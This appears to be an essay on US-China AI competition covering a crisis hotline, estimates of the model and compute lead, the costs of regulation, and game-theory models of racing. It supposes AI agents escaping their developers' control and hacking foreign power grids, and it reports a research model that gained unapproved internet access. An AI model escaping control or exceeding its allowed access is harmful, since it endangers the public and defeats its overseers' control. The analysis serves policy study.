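Neither side accepted inspections or limits on which models its companies may train or how fast, and neither promised to test models before release. Even the channel commits them to little. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to justify using it, or what each government would tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

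The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped its developers' control and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers stop the intrusion. But it would also reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of its system, and perhaps how the system worked. A government free to choose whether to report such incidents will be tempted to wait until it is sure the other side has noticed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and regular contact would make a sudden warning easier to believe.

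The agreement does not weaken either country's position in the AI race, which made it acceptable to a president who thought the United States was winning. For the same reason, it does not contradict the claim that regulating AI handicaps the state that does it, since someone who opposes every limit on American developers can still support a telephone line.

### Three versions of a promise in Shenzhen

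Bessent gave more detail about the planned dialogue on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Sharing methods could improve testing in both countries, but it would not oblige either to test. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

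Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". It also quotes him telling an audience that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the rules he opposed as global. In September Trump had wanted no change at all, and by November he accepted minimum guardrails that the two leaders had not defined.

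The most substantial claim came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement in three ways: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

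If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone would be forbidden to choose its own target after losing its radio link, and both armies would have to give up weapons they want. If humans need only launch major operations, a general could order an attack and leave every later choice to the machines. Neither army would have to change anything, because generals already order attacks.

In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xi may have agreed to something more specific in private. For now, the only evidence for the agreement is one American minister's description, and China has not publicly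 committed itself to any of the three versions.

These accounts also do not describe a session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, although both governments had promised another round for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published even one agreed sentence on military AI there, it would at least show which of Bessent's versions Xi had accepted.

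## How much rules slow a leader, and how large the lead is

China's developers caught up quickly under binding rules, but they could learn from American companies. The leading country has nobody ahead of it to learn from, so delays may set it back more. How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the lead, and estimates of the American lead published in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months or more.

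### Measuring the gap between models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from psychological testing, treating AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%.

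CAISI puts every model on one scale by estimating the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so its odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4.

DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only about two months. That estimate differs from CAISI's mostly because of the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test or accidentally train on its questions. Scores near the top also bunch together, as with MMLU. CAISI committed to its list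 of tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to report.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

A shorter estimate from the same institute is often cited in this debate. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep to themselves. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so people sometimes treat the four months as China's lag. The estimate also depends on how the lag is calculated. The average gap was eight index points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the gap equals almost seven months of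 progress at that rate.

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why such figures disagree. Scores jump with each new model, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. If the leader scores 100 in January and 110 in July, and the follower scores 105 in September, the follower is eight months behind when matched with the January model and two months behind when matched with the July model. A straight line between the leader's two scores passes 105 in April, which gives a lag of five months. scaling01 prefers the line, and CAISI also fits trend lines.

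Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Business Today (2026), found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October as the lowest on record, but Stanford's figure for March was lower, so these estimates plainly use different measures.

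A percentage gap like this is hard to interpret even when the scores are right. Stanford has relied on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. If the top score there is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is 40 points, which means users prefer the higher-scoring model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 2.7% figure therefore does not mean that Chinese models can do 97.3% of what American ones can.

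Kimi K3's release in July 2026 showed how far votes and harder tests can diverge. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of website coding. The newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the American lead from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months.

A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did about half the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the model's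 preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

Chinese models may still be gaining in some areas. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK institute found downloadable models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks. By November, estimates of the overall lead had gone back up. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, at up to nine.

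Seven or eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models, but nobody has a good estimate for unreleased ones. Anthropic gave Mythos only a restricted release, and Chinese companies may hold models back too. The unreleased models matter most if AI is speeding up AI research.

### Measuring the gap in compute

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, the same as Wang's.

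Satellite pictures also suggest that China is behind in computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and do less computing per unit of power.

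Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study also leaves out data centres that Chinese customers rent abroad. Such renting is generally legal, and it lets Chinese companies train on more compute than China contains.

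This lead can be compared with the one in models by estimating how long compute takes to grow sevenfold. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes a little over two years. Chinese models trail American ones by only about a third of that time. They benefit from published research, distillation and rented chips, while American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories.

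### What the rules cost

The cheapest rules under discussion are those requiring disclosure and testing for dangerous abilities. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test AI models, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a company would spend $25 million on the same work. In 2025 he expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%.

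He then applies these figures to compute. Suppose the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, and rules raise the cost of training by 2% (1% now and 1% for later audits and chip checks). The same money then buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best (10 ÷ 1.02). If costs rise by only 1%, the model is 9.9 times as large. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by 2% in about eight days, so on this estimate the rules would set American developers back by roughly a week.

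The weakest part of the calculation is the 1% figure, which rests on the impressions of a few unnamed employees. Alexander also considers a figure ten times higher. A 10% cost would reduce the advantage to about 9.1-fold, a loss equal to five or six weeks of growth. Ten such rules would double the cost of training and halve the advantage to fivefold, a loss of about nine months of growth. He concedes that rules could then change the outcome of a close race.

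The calculation also treats every cost as money. An American company can pay for an extra team of testers, but spending more cannot make up for a month in which the law forbids it to train. The result holds only for very large companies. For a developer that spends $100 million on training, the same $25 million for tests would add a quarter to its costs. This is a good reason to exempt smaller developers, as the Illinois audit requirement does with its revenue threshold.

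Testing before release takes more time but does not slow development. Under the June order, a developer that gives the government the full 30 days loses up to a month of sales from each new model, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime. A limit on the pace of development would slow a leader the most. According to the simulations already described, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay later milestones by months. There is no comparable estimate for rules on the many businesses that use AI, and the best evidence comes from European data protection law.

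### What chip sales would cost

Selling advanced chips to China would shrink the US lead far more than any disclosure rule would. The Institute for Progress expected the sales under discussion in 2025 to cut the US advantage in compute from tenfold to twofold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that is a loss of about 21 months, some eighty times the delay from a 2% increase in training costs. In one of the institute's more extreme scenarios, China ends up with more compute than the United States.

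The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress also doubts that sales would hold back Chinese chip makers, because they already cannot meet demand.

These are estimates of the effect of large sales, which have not happened, partly because Beijing discouraged them. But smuggling is already happening. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, the American advantage would be 1.5 times as large without them, a difference equal to about five months of growth. By these figures, a government that wanted to protect its lead would gain far more by enforcing its export controls than by repealing a law like SB 53.

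### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company announced a two-week pause in August in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

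The September pause lasted eleven days, or about 5% of a seven-month lead. If OpenAI made no progress during either pause, the two together delayed it by 25 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the August pause covered only some of the training, and researchers could still plan experiments and analyse old ones. In November the company released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released them sooner without the pauses.

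OpenAI took this risk while its American competitors, which are much closer behind it than any Chinese company, were free to keep training. So a leading developer can stop for a week or two without an obvious disaster. We can infer little from this about a six-month pause, during which investors might move their money and researchers might change employers. OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, whereas a company under a legal pause would have to wait for a regulator.

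### A rule that delays every generation

A one-time delay matters less than a recurring one. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, except for the seven-month lead, which is close to the measured one.

Suppose a rule delays each new generation of American models by 2.5 months. This is about the midpoint of Amodei's 60 to 90 days and assumes that all work stops during the wait. China has no such rule, but its developers copy American progress, so 40% of the delay, or one month per generation, passes on to them. The American lead therefore shrinks by 1.5 months per generation, and a seven-month lead lasts 7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7 generations. If a generation takes six months without the rule and 8.5 months with it, China catches up after a little more than three years.

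| What changes | Lead lost per generation | Generations until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 1.5 months | 4.7 |
| The follower copies nothing | 2.5 months | 2.8 |
| The follower slows only from the third generation | 2.5 months twice, then 1.5 | 3.3 |
| The lead is four months at the start | 1.5 months | 2.7 |
| Growing compute adds a month of lead per generation | 0.5 months | 14 |
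| Growing compute adds 1.5 months of lead per generation | None | The lead lasts |

Copying makes a large difference, and nobody has measured how much of the leader's delay passes on to the follower. It could easily be less than 40%. The follower may also slow down late, as in the third row, because it starts with a backlog of American progress to copy.

There is better evidence that the compute advantage will grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, Epoch estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. If the American advantage rose from sevenfold to tenfold, the increase would equal nearly five months of growth in compute. It would add somewhat more than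 one month to the lead in models if the two leads stayed in their present proportion. One such rise per generation would offset most of the delay, but the ratio cannot keep rising like that for long.

The example assumes a rule that stops development. A rule that delayed only release would shorten the lead in released models once, by at most 2.5 months. If the delay also kept foreign companies from getting access to new models, more of it would pass on to them.

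### Rules that one country adopted alone

American satellite makers are the best example of an industry hurt by a unilateral rule. Congress decided that American companies had passed on sensitive knowledge when they helped investigate the failure of Chinese rockets carrying their satellites. From 1999, it required the government to treat commercial communications satellites as munitions. Every foreign sale needed a State Department licence, even if the satellite contained only a few American parts. The French company Alcatel began to offer satellites with no American parts, which buyers could launch on Chinese rockets.

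By one widely quoted industry estimate, the American share of the market fell from 83% before 1999 to 50% by 2008. Congress did not relax the controls until 2013. In a 2007 government survey, space companies blamed the controls for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, and put the cost of compliance at $49 million a year. The companies had an interest in reporting high figures, and the telecoms crash of 2000 also disrupted the market. Still, the reported lost sales averaged about twelve times the compliance costs a year. An estimate that counts only testers and paperwork, as Alexander's does at first, can miss most of the damage if customers can buy elsewhere.

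The closest parallel in AI is a rule that makes foreign customers doubt whether they can rely on American models, such as the June directive that barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. A business in Brazil that fears losing access can download a Chinese model instead. A requirement that Anthropic report accidents to California gives that business no such reason to switch.

In the 1990s, Washington also restricted exports of strong encryption. Companies such as Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. The rule was therefore failing to keep strong encryption from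 foreigners, and American exporters resented it.

The damage to the industry is harder to find. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the encryption controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The government dropped most of them in January 2000, so nobody could test the forecast, but American companies had dominated the world market for browsers and operating systems throughout. The lasting harm was to security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weak keys. A few good programmers could write encryption software from published mathematics. Frontier AI is harder to replace, so a similar rule might stay effective for longer.

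There are better studies of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the law took effect. Two years later, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison implied they would have without the law. The effect was like a 20% rise in the cost of data. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.

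These costs are large, but European companies did not bear all of them, because the GDPR covers anyone who offers goods or services to people in the EU. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to Europeans. Profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at the companies that sold more to Europeans. Large technology companies were almost unaffected, while small ones lost nearly twice the average share of their profits.

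A state with a big market can thus make foreign competitors follow its rules when they sell there. AI laws that apply to every model on sale in the country can do this, but they cannot reach a model that a Chinese company trains and uses at home. The GDPR is also much more like Colorado's original AI Act than like SB 53. It supports Alexander's view that rules on thousands of ordinary businesses cost more than rules on a few rich developers.

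The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The rule was unilateral at first. Foreign competitors could still pay bribes, and German companies could deduct them from their taxable income. Other countries later adopted similar bans.

Economists disagree about whether the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act hurt American business. John Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act: A New Perspective*, compared American market shares in countries where bribery was common with those where it was not, and found no sign that the law had reduced exports. James Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, also looked at investment, joint ventures and aircraft sales, and found that American business in bribery-prone countries fell sharply after the law passed in 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making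 bribery much less important in foreign business, as the handicap claim predicts.

American companies then had a reason to want their foreign competitors bound by the same rules. In 1988 Congress asked the president to negotiate an agreement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 1997, twenty years after the United States passed its own law, OECD members signed a convention that obliges them to prosecute foreign bribery and to submit to regular reviews by one another. Even after more than forty countries had joined, some still complained that the 1977 law put American companies at a disadvantage, and in February 2025 Trump paused most enforcement of it on that ground.

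The precedent gives hope that others will eventually follow, but the conditions for AI are worse. Most of the competitors in 1997 were American allies, and China has never joined the convention. A company that loses a contract to a bribe can also compete for the next one. With a lead of seven or eight months in AI, the United States could wait twenty years for others to match a reporting rule, but a rule that took 1.5 months off its lead with every generation would use up that lead before then.

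## Whether racing is the best reply to a racing rival

A rule might be worth having even if it reduced the United States' lead over China. That depends on how dangerous a race is and on whether China would hold back if the United States did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show under which conditions the rule is worth having.

### Two games in one table

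Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. If nothing goes wrong, each gets a payoff of 6 when both make the same choice, while a state that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 2. But if either races, a catastrophe happens with probability r, and both then get −20 instead. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What a state does | What its rival does | Payoff without catastrophe | Average payoff | If r = 5% | If r = 20% |
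|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Restrains | 10 | 10 − 30r | 8.5 | 4 |
| Restrains | Races | 2 | 2 − 22r | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| Races | Races | 6 | 6 − 26r | 4.7 | 0.8 |

When r is 5%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8.5 instead of 6 if the rival restrains itself, and 4.7 instead of 0.9 if the rival races. So both race and get 4.7 each, although each would get 6 if both restrained themselves.

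At a 20% risk, a lone racer gets only 4, compared with 6 under mutual restraint, so neither state gains by breaking away. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. The incentive to break away disappears where 10 − 30r equals 6, at a risk (r) of about 13%.

Mutual racing is stable in the assurance game too, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 0.8 by racing and −2.4 by holding back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields 6p − 2.4(1 − p) on average and racing yields 4p + 0.8(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above about 62%. A government that is 50% confident of its rival's restraint should race, but it should hold back if inspections raise its confidence to 80%. Verification can therefore change a state's best choice without changing the payoffs. At a risk of 5%,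 verification alone cannot do this, because racing is better even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

If a rival is certain to race, a state still does better by racing too. The advantage is 4(1 − r), however bad the catastrophe would be, because the rival has already exposed both states to it. This supports the handicap claim, but it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to more than about 32%, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

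The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington should then race as well. Inspectors would be less useful then than evidence that persuaded Beijing that the risk was higher. A larger prize also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If a lone racer stood to get 20 instead of 10, restraint would become stable only at a risk of 35%.

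### Why close rivals cut corners

The table makes racing a yes-or-no choice, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how much safety to give up by setting a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team also has a randomly assigned capability, and the one with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's safe success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

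In the model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.5 face a 25% chance of disaster if neither knows its own capability or the other's. With five teams, the chance is 70%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero, because a team that is less averse to losing has less reason to take risks.

In this model, information raises the chance of disaster. With two teams, the chance rises to 50% if each learns its own capability, and to 52% if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it would probably lose otherwise. A leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay in front. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

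Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. They added a measure of decisiveness, which determines how much a small advantage improves the odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, and 99% at 50. Cutting corners achieves little when luck matters a lot, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless decisiveness is high, states are also safer when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, because some find that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

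Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models provide this kind of information. If a few months' lead would settle the contest, news that the two countries are nearly level could make both reckless. But inspections that confirm a rival is keeping to a limit show what it is doing, so the warning applies to them only if they also reveal how capable it is.

Danger can also come from the state that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to use it more safely. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind deploys the risky version, so the shared danger falls if it draws level. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep China a few months behind for the sake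 of safety. A much larger lead might deter China from deploying early, but it would alarm Beijing.

The three also find that making a technology safer can lead states to take more risks with it. The payoff table can produce an extreme case, in which two states restrain themselves because the risk is 20%, and safety research then halves it. A lone racer now gets 7, more than the 6 each state gets when both show restraint, so each is tempted to race. If both do, each gets 3.4 and they accept a 10% risk of catastrophe that they were previously avoiding. Safety research without an agreement can therefore leave both worse off, although it helps if they were going to race anyway.

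### When mutual restraint is stable

A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a simple test of which game two countries are in. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both develop it at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one speeds up, the other's chance falls to x, and the added danger costs both countries c. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

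(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If being first is worth 8 more than being second, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, the country gains 1.6 (0.2 × 8). Once the danger outweighs that gain, mutual restraint becomes stable. Whether racing is the best reply therefore depends on what both governments believe about the prize and the danger, so it can change without any change in the technology.

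*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence imply that the race is an assurance game. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A rival that expects to be at another state's mercy has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

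Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its restrained rival. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is just 11% confident that its rival will too, whereas the earlier example required 62% confidence. That is why they think an agreement could work even with very imperfect verification.

They show that losing control would be disastrous under the racers' own assumptions. They take no position on how likely it is, although they argue that an advance fast enough to be decisive would be especially hard to control. They also assume that states seek security rather than domination. A government that wants to dominate might race against a restrained rival and accept considerable risk.

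*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by giving states a different goal. Each seeks security, defined as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows development, any state that does more of it falls behind, so both cut it to the minimum. This follows because a shared catastrophe does not reduce either state's security in the model. The paper leaves catastrophe out because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. Politicians may reason this way, but that does not make minimal safety work a wise choice.

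States may race even if they take the risk of catastrophe into account. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, examines a contest in which each side fears that the other will deploy first. If the same disaster hits everyone no matter who deploys, its cost appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out. Both therefore deploy too early, however severe the disaster. The cost also cancels in the payoff table, but only when a state expects its rival to race. The paper differs from Katzke and Futerman mainly on whether a state can realistically expect its rival not to race.

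*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can continuously adjust their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of that research. The companies race when the danger is low and slow down when it is high, even without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

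Suppose racing makes the profits of two evenly matched companies grow by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as the companies can. If both companies slow to the pace of safety research, they give up ten percentage points of annual growth. Slowing down leaves them both better off only if racing carries a risk equivalent to a constant hazard of at least 10% a year. When safety research is faster, the companies lose less growth because they don't have to slow down as much.

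In the slower pattern, the leader can lose its lead. It develops up to a chosen level of risk and then stops until either safety research or the follower catches up, while the follower keeps racing. This is close to what Dodge and Hochberg fear from a ceiling on AI. In the model, the leader accepts this because a disaster would end its own profits as well. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

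### When only one side is careful

A state can bind its own developers but not its rival's. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when safety rules help. In one of their examples, developers who skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers in the model imitate whoever is doing well.

If everyone is careless, rewards arrive 1.5 times as fast, but developers keep them only if they avoid a setback. In a short race for a large prize, carelessness is better for the whole group when the risk of a setback is below 33%. But carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below 78%, because a careless developer takes the entire prize from a careful one. Rules help when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range they hold back useful progress, and above it developers take precautions anyway.

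In a long race, the returns along the way matter more than the final prize, and careful developers do much better. Rules can still do harm there if the risks are small, so the model gives some support to people who fear overregulation. But it also shows why developers in a short race may need rules they would not choose for themselves. These rules have to reach all the competitors, because a careful developer facing a careless one in a short race gets almost nothing, which fits the handicap claim.

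*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar game. If players must always be careful or always careless, carelessness is the only stable outcome when the risk is below about 52%, and care is the only one when it is above 92%. Between those levels, either can be stable. The figures differ from those of Han and colleagues because they depend on the payoffs and on what counts as stable. Neither set of figures shows how much risk a government should accept in the real world.

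*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a leader may do best to hold back even while its rival races. In the paper, each state can race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state is safe. Since a pausing state can still win, "pause" here means something closer to slow, careful development than to a complete stop.

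Suppose that the winner takes everything, that the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and that both are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. By the model's formulas, if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader should pause even though the laggard keeps racing. Pausing alone handicaps the leader, cutting its chance of winning to 62%, but it no longer risks causing the catastrophe itself. The laggard has little to lose, so it races to improve its odds.

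The payoff table gives the opposite answer because it assumes that a single racer creates the full danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness matters, so a leader that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely. The answer therefore depends largely on whether American caution would make the world safer while China raced. Caution would help if the main danger came from the most advanced system and the United States still built it first, but it would help much less if any of several laboratories could cause the disaster.

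A smaller lead weakens the case for acting alone. If the two states are level and everything else stays the same, a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if a catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as a win is good.

### Repeated play and the last round

Governments can change their policies every few months, so a state that cheats has to consider how its rival will respond. Suppose the payoffs for a 5% risk are yearly returns and both states would survive a catastrophe. Each state holds back until it catches the other racing, then races for good. A cheat gains 2.5 a year until its rival finds out, and after that gets 1.3 a year less than it would have from continued restraint.

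If detection takes two years, the cheater gains 5, and it takes nearly four years of mutual racing to cancel that gain. If detection takes three months, the gain is about 0.6, and mutual racing cancels it within half a year. Fast detection can thus sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, where a single promise would fail. It is a technical question whether inspectors could find a secret training run that quickly.

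This works only if both states care enough about later rounds and neither knows when the last one will come. If they knew, they would race in the last round because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model so that AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If the chance is 10% a round, the countries can expect nine more rounds of ordinary returns before AGI arrives, but if it is 50%, they can expect only one. Losing future cooperation then matters little compared with the prize for being first, and a winner that could disable its rival's AI programme would not have to fear punishment at all. The belief that a lead in AI compounds therefore strengthens the case for cheating as well as for racing.

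Secrecy has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, a cheat builds a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that verification slows the race while AGI is under development but adds instability near the end, when one side might break out.

An agreement would thus be easiest to enforce while AGI still seemed distant, but governments may not see enough danger at that stage to want one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate during development, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. These earlier risks would give a state a reason to slow down before the last round.

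### Is there a race at all?

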